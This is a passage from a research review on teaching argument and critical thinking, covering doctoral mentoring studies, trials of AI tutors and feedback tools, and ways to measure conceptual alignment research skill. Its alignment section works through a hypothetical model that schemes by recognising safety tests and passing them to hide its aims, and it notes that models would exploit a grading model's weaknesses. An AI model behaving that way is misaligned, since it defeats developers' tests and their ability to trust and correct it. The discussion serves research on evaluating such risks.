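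Students in the Princeton seminar on argument mapping worked in small groups and received individual comments. The seminar is the closest thing to a controlled test of this kind of teaching, but we can't tell from it how much the personal attention contributed.

### Who helps doctoral students improve

Pooled studies linked mentoring in critical thinking courses to larger gains. Research training may matter more than this mentoring. It is also closer to a real apprenticeship, since it lasts for years and the mentors do the same work as the students.

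The most direct measurements of skill come from a 2019 study by Feldon, Litson and colleagues, *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*. They recruited 336 new doctoral students in biology at 53 American universities and followed them for four years. Each year, the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited. Two raters scored each piece on twelve skills, such as designing experiments and identifying alternative explanations, without knowing who had written it.

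Students improved more in laboratories where postdocs (researchers with a doctorate but usually no permanent post yet) took part in discussions. Nothing supervisors did, in the laboratory or as mentors, significantly predicted improvement. For steady improvement over the four years, the odds ratio for having active postdocs was 4.2. Feldon and colleagues say that students with active postdocs and senior students around them were more than four times as likely to improve, but an odds ratio of 4.2 means a smaller increase in likelihood. If 25% of students without active postdocs improved steadily, 58% of those with them would have, which is 2.3 times as many.

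The estimate is also very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1), and 57% of the writing scores were missing by the fourth year. The year-to-year results are weaker still, with only 7% of students (about 20 people) making what the researchers counted as a positive move between the third and fourth years.

Selection could explain part of the result, because strong students may prefer laboratories with lively discussions. However, having postdocs in the laboratory did not by itself predict improvement, which is some evidence against the idea that students do better simply because their laboratories are larger or richer. In interviews, students described postdocs giving them hands-on instruction and feedback, so teaching is a plausible explanation. But a postdoc's suggestions could also have improved a student's project, and therefore the write-up, without making the student more skilled.

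Supervisors may still matter. If nearly all of them join laboratory discussions, the group who don't is too small for a useful comparison. Some of what students learn from postdocs may also have come from the supervisor originally.

Fabian Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, dealt with selection much better. In 1933 the Nazi government began expelling Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities, and about 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts. Göttingen lost some of the best mathematicians in the world, while other departments lost nobody. Waldinger used these differences to estimate how the quality of a department's professors, measured by citations, affected its doctoral students. A fall of one standard deviation in professor quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of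 becoming a full professor by 10 points.

The government did not choose which professors to expel by how good their students were, and students who had already enrolled could hardly have foreseen the expulsions. This is therefore strong evidence that eminent professors help their students, but it doesn't show that they do so by teaching. Students also lost professors who suggested good problems, knew journal editors and wrote influential references. The measure covers whole departments, so some of the benefit may come from professors other than a student's own supervisor.

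*Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used data on nearly 40,000 scientists to compare the protégés of mentors who later won a prize with those of mentors who had similar records at the time but did not. Protégés of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become scientific superstars.

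The prizes could not have attracted these students, because the mentors hadn't won them yet. But a bright student may recognize a promising mentor before the mentor wins a prize. Access is an even more likely explanation here than in Waldinger's study, because a prizewinner can nominate former students for prizes or introduce them to people who will.

Protégés did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor. This makes it less likely that they succeeded just by inheriting a good topic. They may have learned a more general skill, such as how to choose a problem, which would be an example of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. But the most gifted scientists are also the most likely to work independently, whoever trained them.

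### Learning a mentor's mistakes

Apprentices who copy a mentor's judgement will copy the bad parts along with the good. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes Polanyi as saying that an apprentice can pick up rules that even the master doesn't know, but only by imitating him to that extent "uncritically". This is the main attraction of apprenticeship and also its main danger, because if neither of them knows they are following a rule, neither can ask whether it is a good one.

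Apprentice tailors have some protection against learning a master's mistakes, because clothes with weak seams come apart and the apprentice can see why. Collins and colleagues make a similar point when they say that craft apprentices learn to correct themselves partly because they can see their errors in the product. If a philosophy supervisor habitually dismisses a good objection, no visible failure exposes the mistake, and her students may learn to dismiss the objection too.

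One remedy is to have several mentors, which AFT says helps apprentices see that nobody has all the expertise. Suppose each supervisor misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, three supervisors will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they learned the same blind spot from one teacher, all three could miss it up to 30% of the time. Students should therefore look for supervisors who trained in different places and disagree with each other.

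Articulation should help too, because a student who has to explain why an objection fails may discover that the objection holds. But this works only for the part of a mentor's judgement that someone can put into words.

None of these studies measured how often students pick up their mentors' mistakes. Prizes and citations would measure this poorly, because colleagues who share a mistake won't penalise anyone for making it. It would be better to have supervisors and their new students judge the same arguments, some with planted flaws, and then retest the students on similar arguments after a year or two. If students had begun to miss the kinds of flaws their own supervisor missed, more than the kinds other supervisors missed, they would probably have learned this from their supervisor.

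## Trials of AI tutors and automated feedback on arguments

A language model can comment on every draft a student writes, which few supervisors have time to do. In trials, students usually produce better arguments while they have this feedback. Whether they argue better afterwards seems to depend on how much of the judging they did themselves. Very few researchers have tested whether any improvement carries over to a different kind of problem.

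### How a tool responds to an argument

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, describe a chatbot for secondary-school pupils called MAIKE. In their own made-up example, a pupil writes that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly, and that getting the right answer means we have learned. The chatbot then works in four steps:

1. *Diagnosis.* A language model labels the essay's main position, claims, reasons and opposing views, and rates each as strong or weak. Here it picks out the second sentence, because a right answer doesn't prove that anyone has learned.
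2. *Question.* The model writes eight possible questions and selects one: "How does getting the right answer show that you have learned?"
3. *Discussion.* The pupil says he might only have copied the answer. The chatbot asks what would show that he had done more than copy.
4. *Revision.* The chatbot asks how he will change the essay but does not suggest any wording. He adds that a learner should be able to explain the answer and solve a similar problem without AI.

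Other tools find the gap in much the same way but leave the student less to do. They may hint at where the problem is, explain it, or rewrite the sentence. In *Critical Inker*, Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) built two versions of a tool, one that marks faulty inferences and explains them and one that asks questions until the writer states the problem. Like an argument map, the tool separates reasons that support a claim on their own from reasons that support it only together. It then checks each inference, assuming the evidence is true.

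Favero and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some support for feedback in the form of questions instead of explanations. People spotted flawed statements more accurately when an AI system questioned them than when it explained. But only seven people tried Critical Inker, too few to compare its two versions.

These tools also make mistakes. Critical Inker classified 87% of test inferences correctly. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would classify all the inferences in a ten-inference essay correctly about 25% of the time. The test used pairs of short statements, so the tool may do worse on real essays. One user complained that the chatbot asked a question that the next few sentences answered.

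Tutoring software is much older than language models, but the designers of early systems such as AutoTutor had to write every feedback rule by hand (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*). A designer can now build a conversational tutor from a single prompt, which is one reason there are so many new tools and so few good tests of them.

### Better drafts and later performance

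An AI tool might improve the text a student writes with it, the student's later performance without it, or transfer to other kinds of problems. A study that measures only the first can't show whether the student learned anything.

*Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the first two can differ. The study randomly assigned 48 course sections, with 1,176 first-year science students at four universities, to four kinds of feedback. Over ten weeks, the students wrote and revised three scientific arguments. In three of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 commented on drafts but was not allowed to rewrite them. In the last week, about two weeks after the final assignment, everyone wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision and without AI. Graders scored arguments from 4 to 16.

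| Feedback on drafts | Average improvement from draft to revision | Average score later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two other students | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-evaluation, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-evaluation, two other students, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

AI feedback alone improved revised drafts by 0.25 standard deviations more than feedback from other students did, but on the later test it was 0.12 standard deviations behind. The later difference could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.04, so a useful gain over feedback from other students is unlikely.

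Students who had to judge their own drafts before seeing the AI feedback scored 0.27 and 0.36 standard deviations higher on the later test than students who had feedback only from other students. Self-evaluation alone might have produced the whole gain, and the trial can't rule this out because no group evaluated its own drafts without AI. The students who judged their own drafts also did more work, as Ates acknowledges. The students with only peer feedback had some practice in judging arguments too, because they commented on each other's drafts, and this may be why they kept up with the students who had only AI feedback.

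The final task used a new topic but asked for the same kind of argument, and graders used the same criteria. It therefore measured unassisted performance and near transfer, but not far transfer.

### Which students benefit

Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026), in *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*, studied 801 secondary-school students who each wrote more than one argumentative text. For the second text, one group received AI feedback and the other received prompts to assess their own work. AI feedback helped weaker writers most, and the prompts helped stronger writers most. In both cases, students who were less receptive to feedback benefited more. Weaker writers may have gained less from the prompts because they could not see what was wrong with their own essays. Jansen and colleagues conclude that AI feedback could narrow the gap between weak and strong writers.

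By contrast, Ates found in an exploratory analysis that the disadvantage of AI feedback alone on the later test without AI was larger among students who had begun with poorer skills in using feedback. The two findings are compatible, because Jansen and colleagues' result concerns a text for which students received feedback, while Ates's concerns what students could do later. The students who need the most help with a draft may also learn the least from being told how to fix it.

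Smaller trials have had mixed results. *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* reports a randomised trial with 90 tenth-graders. One group was taught with Argument-Driven Inquiry, another with the same method plus ChatGPT's Study Mode, which guides students with questions, and a third was the control. The Study Mode group gained significantly more than both other groups in scientific argument and critical thinking. Because one comparison group had the same method without AI, the method alone can't explain the result. But a trial with only about 30 students per group is likely to overestimate any significant effect it finds. The trial also tested students only before and after the intervention, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

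Favero and colleagues randomly assigned 65 Swiss secondary-school students to MAIKE or to a much simpler chatbot. Both used the same language model and had instructions not to write any of the essay. Among the 62 students they analysed, essays improved for 12 of the 30 who used MAIKE and 13 of the 32 who used the simpler chatbot. But MAIKE users spent 56% of their messages discussing ideas, compared with 44% for the other group.

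This result is disappointing for such an elaborate system, but not decisive. With groups this small, the true difference in the share of students who improved could be nearly 25 percentage points in either direction. The scoring was also noisy. Two teachers used five scales, and the researchers had to drop two of the scales because the teachers agreed on them no better than chance. MAIKE users who more often made a real change to the essay after discussing ideas improved more. But this was the strongest of 13 correlations the researchers examined, and better students may simply be more likely to act on a discussion.

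Some classroom studies provide even weaker evidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool*, report learning gains from a tool that combines argument diagrams with AI suggestions. Only one class, of 14 students, took a quiz both before and after using the tool, and there was no comparison group.

### What remains after a week

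An ordinary chatbot will write an essay for anyone who asks, so it could do more harm than a specially designed tutor. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested the effects of AI access on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so.

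Students allowed to use AI wrote better essays, by 0.34 standard deviations. They also scored 0.28 higher on a test that everyone took without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, again without AI, they scored 0.21 higher on a second test and 0.24 higher on a new essay about the same topic.

The results after a week are encouraging but uncertain, with p-values of .068 for the test and .083 for the essay. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

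The tests covered facts and concepts, so they show that students learned more about carbon capture, not that they learned to argue. The later essay is more relevant, and its largest improvement was in the use of evidence and examples, at 0.35. But students who remember more facts about a topic can use more evidence without reasoning any better. An essay on an unrelated topic would have tested whether their reasoning had improved.

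Contractor and Reyes also read students' conversations with ChatGPT and grouped the students by how they had used it. They call the use augmentation when the AI works with the student, for example by explaining a concept, and automation when it does the work instead. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was ahead of students without AI.

| Use | Share of AI users | Essay with AI | Essay a week later | Test at once | Test a week later |
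|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 61% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Both | 27% | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Automation | 9% | 1.50 | −0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

It looks as if students who used AI only to do the work for them (automation) lost their whole lead within a week, while those who used it only for augmentation kept most of theirs. Students who did both were still ahead, but by less than half as much as before. However, only access to AI was randomly assigned. Students chose how to use it, and those who asked for a finished essay may have been less interested in the topic or worse at remembering it. The automation group also had only about six or seven people. Much of the fall in their essay scores was inevitable, since the AI had written most of the first essay and none of the second.

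Better evidence for the distinction comes from experiments that give learners the same AI tool but randomly steer some of them towards using it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four the steered group did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. This supports the idea that how people use AI matters, although one of the four steered learners by requiring them to take notes, which might help with or without AI.

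The Middlebury students used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. Newer models explain topics better but also write better essays, so students may now benefit more from asking them questions and be more tempted to hand over the work.

### The case that AI weakens practice

If people learn to reason by practising, a tool that does the reasoning for them should leave them worse at it. The best experiment supporting this view is by Bastani and colleagues, in Turkish high-school maths classes. Students practised with a largely unrestricted version of GPT-4, a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or no AI. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), AI improved students' work during practice, but on a later exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted version did worse than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints reduced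 this harm but did not clearly produce a gain. Contractor and Reyes put the difference between the two versions at 0.18 standard deviations.

The Turkish and Middlebury results may differ because the students were learning different things. Someone can learn facts about carbon capture by reading an AI model's explanation, but has to solve equations to get better at solving them. Judging arguments is more like solving equations, so the Turkish experiment is probably the better guide to what happens when students let AI find the flaws in arguments for them.

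Other recent studies have similar but less conclusive results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 students on a course in mathematical proof. Every additional 100 messages to a chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam. This is only a correlation, and struggling students have more reason to ask for help. But use of a second tool, which gave feedback only after students had submitted their own attempt at a proof, was not associated with lower scores.

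*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people played a disc game better with AI help, but that the help had no reliable benefit afterwards. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), so good results with AI may be a poor guide to how much someone has learned.

When students work on arguments with an AI tool, they may also adopt its opinions. Favero and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with help from a language model that favoured one side. This changed both the views they expressed in their texts and the opinions they reported afterwards.

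AI can also improve learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by teachers for their own courses improved results on supervised, in-person exams. The trial covered 7,200 students, who could not use AI in the exams. It is far larger than most trials in this field, but the courses did not specifically teach argument. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), however, describes a two-year randomised trial in which an AI tutor designed to coach students instead of giving answers did no better than ordinary practice software.

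### Success with simulated students

Many researchers who study AI tutors don't test whether people learn from them. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors based on language models. In 77 of them, researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching, for instance by rating the tutor's replies. Only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. Only nine measured the results of a tutor that estimated what the learner knew, used that estimate to choose its next step, and followed an explicit teaching strategy. Evidence on transfer and lasting learning was especially limited.

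*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a system that debates with people who accept a fallacious argument, such as that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor looks for gaps in the person's defence of the argument. In this example, it might ask for evidence that the friend had ever affected the candidate's work, or challenge the assumption that friends share each other's faults.

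The researchers had GPT-4o play the student in 1,000 conversations with LFTutor and 1,000 with an ordinary chatbot. Another language model checked the conversations for eight faults, such as going off topic or giving in to the student. LFTutor passed 84.5% of these checks on average, compared with 31.2% for the ordinary chatbot.

These scores measure how the tutor behaved, not what anyone learned. GPT-4o had instructions to play someone who believed the fallacy, so if it gave way, that would show only how it played the role. The check for whether the tutor gives in is also a doubtful measure of good teaching, because a tutor that never changes its position will pass even when the student has found a good reply.

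Shi and colleagues then had 20 people debate with both systems. They rated LFTutor as more helpful (4.15 out of 5, against 3.35 for the other system), but the study did not test whether they had become better at spotting fallacies. They also argued differently from the students simulated by GPT-4o, which were consistent and repetitive. The real people tried counterexamples, contradicted themselves and complained that the tutor didn't care about their opinions, so a tutor that copes well with simulated students may not cope with real ones.

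### Transfer to new problems

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports one of the few trials to test transfer, a maths study of 165 pupils at five British schools. When pupils got a question wrong, they received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which a human tutor checked and could rewrite each message from Google's LearnLM model. They then answered the first question on a new topic correctly 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM, 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint.

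The advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The tutors changed about a quarter of the AI messages, often to stop the questioning before pupils lost patience, and the result might have been worse without these changes. Each topic built directly on the last, so the result concerns near transfer.

*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a semester-long pilot in which students on a research methods and statistics course used an AI partner that questioned them. The students improved on measures related to the course and on most parts of an AI literacy scale, but not on the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. The redesigned physics course in Tiruneh's study had a similar result without AI.

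The researchers suggest that students mostly used the AI to confirm what they already thought, and that one semester may be too short for general reasoning to improve. The second explanation is reasonable, since Willingham recommends at least three to five years of practice, but if it is right, a pilot this short can't show whether the method works slowly or doesn't work at all.

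## What conceptual alignment work demands and how skill at it could be measured

The Watson-Glaser and similar critical thinking tests were not designed to identify good researchers. Finding out whether training produces better conceptual alignment researchers would require defining what these researchers do and finding a way to score it. A dataset built to test AI models could help with the scoring, but it measures agreement with a few experts, and no published trial appears to have used it on trainees.

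### Research that people can check only by thinking

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they can use a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In most sciences, they can run experiments or check proofs. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people have to judge by thinking and arguing about it, without seeing the answer first. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

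Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how people check it, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Questions can also change category. Some ideas about deceptive AI systems began as speculation, but researchers can now partly test them on real models.

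Conceptual alignment research includes describing how an AI system might become dangerous, clarifying terms such as "agency", and criticising safety methods for systems that don't exist yet. It also includes parts of a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that much of this work concerns AI systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent. People may also have to get some decisions right the first time.

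An earlier forum post, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), made a similar distinction and argued that the field needs both kinds of research. Applied researchers could use skills that universities teach and publish at established conferences, whereas conceptual research relied on the few people who had struggled through a specialist forum for long enough to understand it.

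### Five tasks in one argument

Suppose an AI company wants to release a model that has passed all its safety tests. A researcher worries that the model may be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims until it can safely pursue its own. Her work involves five tasks, though she will probably go back and forth between them.

She first has to choose a question. "Did the model pass?" is easy to answer, but the company needs to know what the model would do if a harmful action could succeed, so she asks how much a pass should reduce the company's worry about scheming.

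Next she has to define her concepts. If "scheming" covers every lie, the tests will find many cases and the question becomes trivial. If it requires a detailed secret plan, a model that simply behaves better whenever it suspects a test won't count. She chooses a definition between the two, under which a model is scheming if it behaves well in order to keep aims that the developers would remove if they knew about them.

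She then argues that the company learns nothing from a pass, because a model with good aims will pass and so will a capable scheming model, which can recognise a test and will try to pass it.

She also looks for objections. One is that a scheming model has to recognise every test, because one slip could expose it. She can reply that developers who notice a slip may train the model not to repeat it, which could make it better at hiding its aims.

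Finally, she weighs the whole case. Suppose she thinks there was a 20% chance of scheming before the tests, that a scheming model would pass 80% of the time, and that a model with good aims would pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance of scheming is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

So "nothing" was only slightly wrong. If a scheming model would pass only 20% of the time, the answer falls to 5%. Experiments can show how often existing models recognise tests, but she needs the figure for a new model that may be better at hiding. Her conclusion therefore depends mostly on her judgement about that figure.

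### What existing tests cover

| Task | Closest existing measures | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None | The test writer or interviewer chooses it |
| Fixing concepts | Scattered items on words that change their meaning | Proposing a definition and repairing it |
| Producing arguments | Essay tests, Kuhn's interviews | Arguments about unfamiliar, technical questions |
| Finding objections | LSAT questions, the Ennis-Weir test, Kuhn's interviews | On the LSAT, thinking of the objection unaided |
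| Weighing a whole case | Reflective judgement interviews, forecasting scores | Interviews score how people justify a view, and forecasts need an event to settle them |

Another limit of the LSAT, according to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), is that its questions about assumptions and refutations essentially test whether an objection would target something the argument needs, and the only possible answers are yes and no. The topics are also usually unsuitable.

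An experiment on language models suggests a way to test how well someone fixes concepts. For each of 20 concepts, Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model produce counterexamples to a definition and another repair the definition, repeatedly. A trainee could do either job. Given the definition of scheming above, she might object that it includes a model that hides a harmless quirk. Experts would still have to decide whether her counterexample works. In the experiment, experts judged many of the language models' counterexamples invalid.

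### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Finding objections is the task that researchers have come closest to measuring well. The index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published in August combines three tests for AI models:

| Test | Weight | Contents | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) | 60% | 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | Rating the arguments as experts did |
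| ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) | 20% | 567 consistency checks | Probabilities and preferences that don't contradict each other |
| DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) | 20% | 407 multiple-choice questions | Correct answers |

DTBench covers a narrow topic, decisions by agents that face copies of themselves or accurate predictions of their own behaviour. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, describes 407 of the benchmark's questions as having objectively correct answers. The index excludes another 130 questions about attitudes to disputed problems.

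ACCoRD would catch someone who gave a 10% chance that a model is scheming and a 15% chance that it is scheming *and* will pass its tests. This is a useful check on how people weigh a case, though consistent answers can still be badly wrong. It would also be easier for people to pass than for models, because a person would remember her first answer, while separate copies of a model answer the related questions.

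LMCA is the best candidate for testing people. Its topics include philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and its 2,140 ratings follow a detailed rubric. Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- *Centrality*: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the argument refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of what it says is true.
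- *Clarity*: whether a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it does no work.
- *Single issue*: whether it sticks to one point.
- *Overall*: how good it is, starting from centrality multiplied by strength.

For example, one could object that a scheming model might not recognise every test. The researcher's argument fails without the claim that the model will recognise every test, so centrality is 1. If the objection makes that claim 40% less credible, strength is 0.4, and centrality times strength is 0.4. Objecting that most experts think scheming is unlikely would get a strength of 0, because the rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the objection does worst.

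Rating can be hard even when the texts are short. One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from pure facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry her. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0 or 0.05 overall, since the premise is an ordinary fact about what she believes, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. It got between 0.95 and 1.

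### Agreement among raters and truth

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments herself. As a check on agreement, four to six raters independently scored about 50 of them, then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement, Cooper and colleagues found that each rater's first scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. After the discussion, they were 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5, the best model in that comparison, was 0.17 away.

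Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the dataset's premise that people can judge an argument more reliably than they can settle the question it is about.

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A trainee who was uniformly harsher than the experts would therefore lose nothing. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, even an ideal rater would score only about 85. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is about 91, which is what one gets from 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests:

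$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

The 85 is an estimate of how consistent the raters are, not how often they are right. The raters work on similar problems and know each other's views, so they may share blind spots. Discussion can also lead people to agree on a mistake, although the raters had instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. A trainee who noticed a flaw that all the raters had missed would lose marks for it.

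Even after discussion, raters disagreed about a critique of the view that poverty doesn't limit anyone's freedom. On that view, only interference by other people can limit freedom. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government had removed theirs at birth, and argued that it would be strange to call only the first of them free to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall and three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, largely because they differed on how compelling the comparison was. A trainee's score on such an item depends on whose intuitions she shares. A trainee whose score rises from 40 to 60 is probably making fewer plain mistakes, but a rise from 80 to 85 could partly come from learning the raters' tastes.

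Later events can provide a better standard for judging answers to some alignment questions. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, suggests grading short-range forecasts and checking safety cases for low-stakes systems, though he thinks nothing similar exists for ethics. Trainees could also read the arguments for and against a prediction about a finished but unpublished experiment, then estimate how likely the prediction is to be correct.

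The dataset would need some editing before anyone used it on people. AI models wrote a disproportionate share of its weak critiques, and the long critiques by its creators are almost always strong, so a trainee could do well by recognising the style. An earlier release, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, also warned that only a small minority of its items were about subjects such as AI safety and decision theory, though its creators planned to add more.

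### Models as markers

On 10 August 2026, the top model on the index was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so newer models have probably done better. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to reach its ceiling in about a year.

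Models this good at rating arguments might be able to give trainees feedback. Cooper's team has one model write a new objection to a position and another rate it using the rubric and the experts' ratings of other objections to the same position. The team says these ratings are fairly accurate. A trainee could submit her own objection for rating and learn within a minute, for example, that it was strong but attacked a minor point. Nobody appears to have tested whether such feedback helps people write better objections, let alone whether they still write better ones once the feedback stops.

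The choice of model for marking would matter. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. Before training, it gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below, and to 10% of the equally bad human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score. An untrained model could therefore give high scores to a trainee's worst objections, especially if she had written them with AI.

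Even the trained marker has weaknesses that its developers expect models would exploit if rewarded for high marks, and a trainee who submits hundreds of objections could exploit them without meaning to. She could avoid this by rating existing critiques and then seeing the expert scores, but most of those scores come without comments, so she would often learn that she was wrong without learning why.

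### Whether anyone can specify or teach philosophical judgement

Some people doubt that a rubric can capture this kind of judgement. Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

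The same doubt applies to teaching people. A sceptic can say that philosophical problems are the ones that have no established method. Some people seem to have better judgement about them than others, but nobody can say what the difference is, so a teacher can't put it in a syllabus. Even choosing which philosophers the students should read takes the judgement that the course is supposed to teach.

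Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks philosophy draws on abilities that people also use elsewhere, such as logical reasoning in mathematics, calibration in forecasting and a feel for language in writing. He thinks much of it may just be clear reasoning about concepts. But he suspects that some philosophy, particularly ethics, has no objectively correct method, so teaching it would be more like introducing someone to a culture. He thinks safety cases are different, because there is a fact about whether a system will be safe.

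*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype for recording the structure of philosophical arguments, which Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. Objections to either the premises or this claim can come from people or later inquiries. A proof checker verifies the arguments that are formal enough. The prototype also has tools for assessing probabilities, but recording a premise doesn't show how plausible it is.

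Formal methods can also distract people. In the comments on adamShimi's post, Rob Bensinger defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach of starting from vague puzzles and trying to make them more precise, citing Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation as an example. adamShimi replied that formal models look more serious than the hazy intuitions behind them, although their purpose is to clarify those intuitions. The two mostly agreed that the aim is to remove confusion. A trainee who formalized a bad definition of scheming without making a mathematical error would still be confused about scheming.

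The sceptic's argument has a gap, because people can often teach what they can't fully state, as apprenticeships show. The Qwen experiment is some evidence that this holds for philosophical judgement. The model learned from 262 rated critiques, without written reasons, and its error in ranking new critiques fell by about half, from 0.111 to 0.053. Some of the judgement behind the ratings can therefore be learned from examples. But in the main experiments the gains came mostly from rejecting bad critiques, and a person might not learn the way the model did. The experiment also shows only that the model came closer to the expert's judgement, which the sceptic may not accept as the right standard.

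### A trial of training

A good trial would recruit more applicants than a programme can take and choose between them by lottery. The others would spend the same number of hours reading and discussing the same alignment papers, but without the exercises and feedback under test. Everyone would then do three tasks without AI:

1. Rate 20 unfamiliar critiques from a dataset like LMCA.
2. Write objections to four positions, half of them on topics that neither group had studied.
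3. Start from a vague worry about an AI system, choose a question, define its terms and write a case for an answer.

Only the third task covers all five kinds of work. The markers should not know who was in which group, and they should come from different research circles. Repeating the tasks six months later would show whether any gain lasted.

The number of people depends on the size of the effect, *d*. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

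$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

A trial needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the average for critical thinking courses. It needs about 25 per group to detect an effect of 0.8. Students in the Melbourne argument mapping course gained about that much, but their gains included the effects of practice and maturation, so it would be rash to plan a trial around them.

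A pre-test reduces the number of people a trial needs because it accounts for differences that existed before the training. If it correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, the required group sizes are multiplied by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which brings them down to about 89 and 13. If the correlation is 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.3 still takes about 131 people per group. Noisy marking increases the number needed. If half the variation in scores is noise, a true effect of 0.3 shows up as 0.21, and the trial needs twice as many people.

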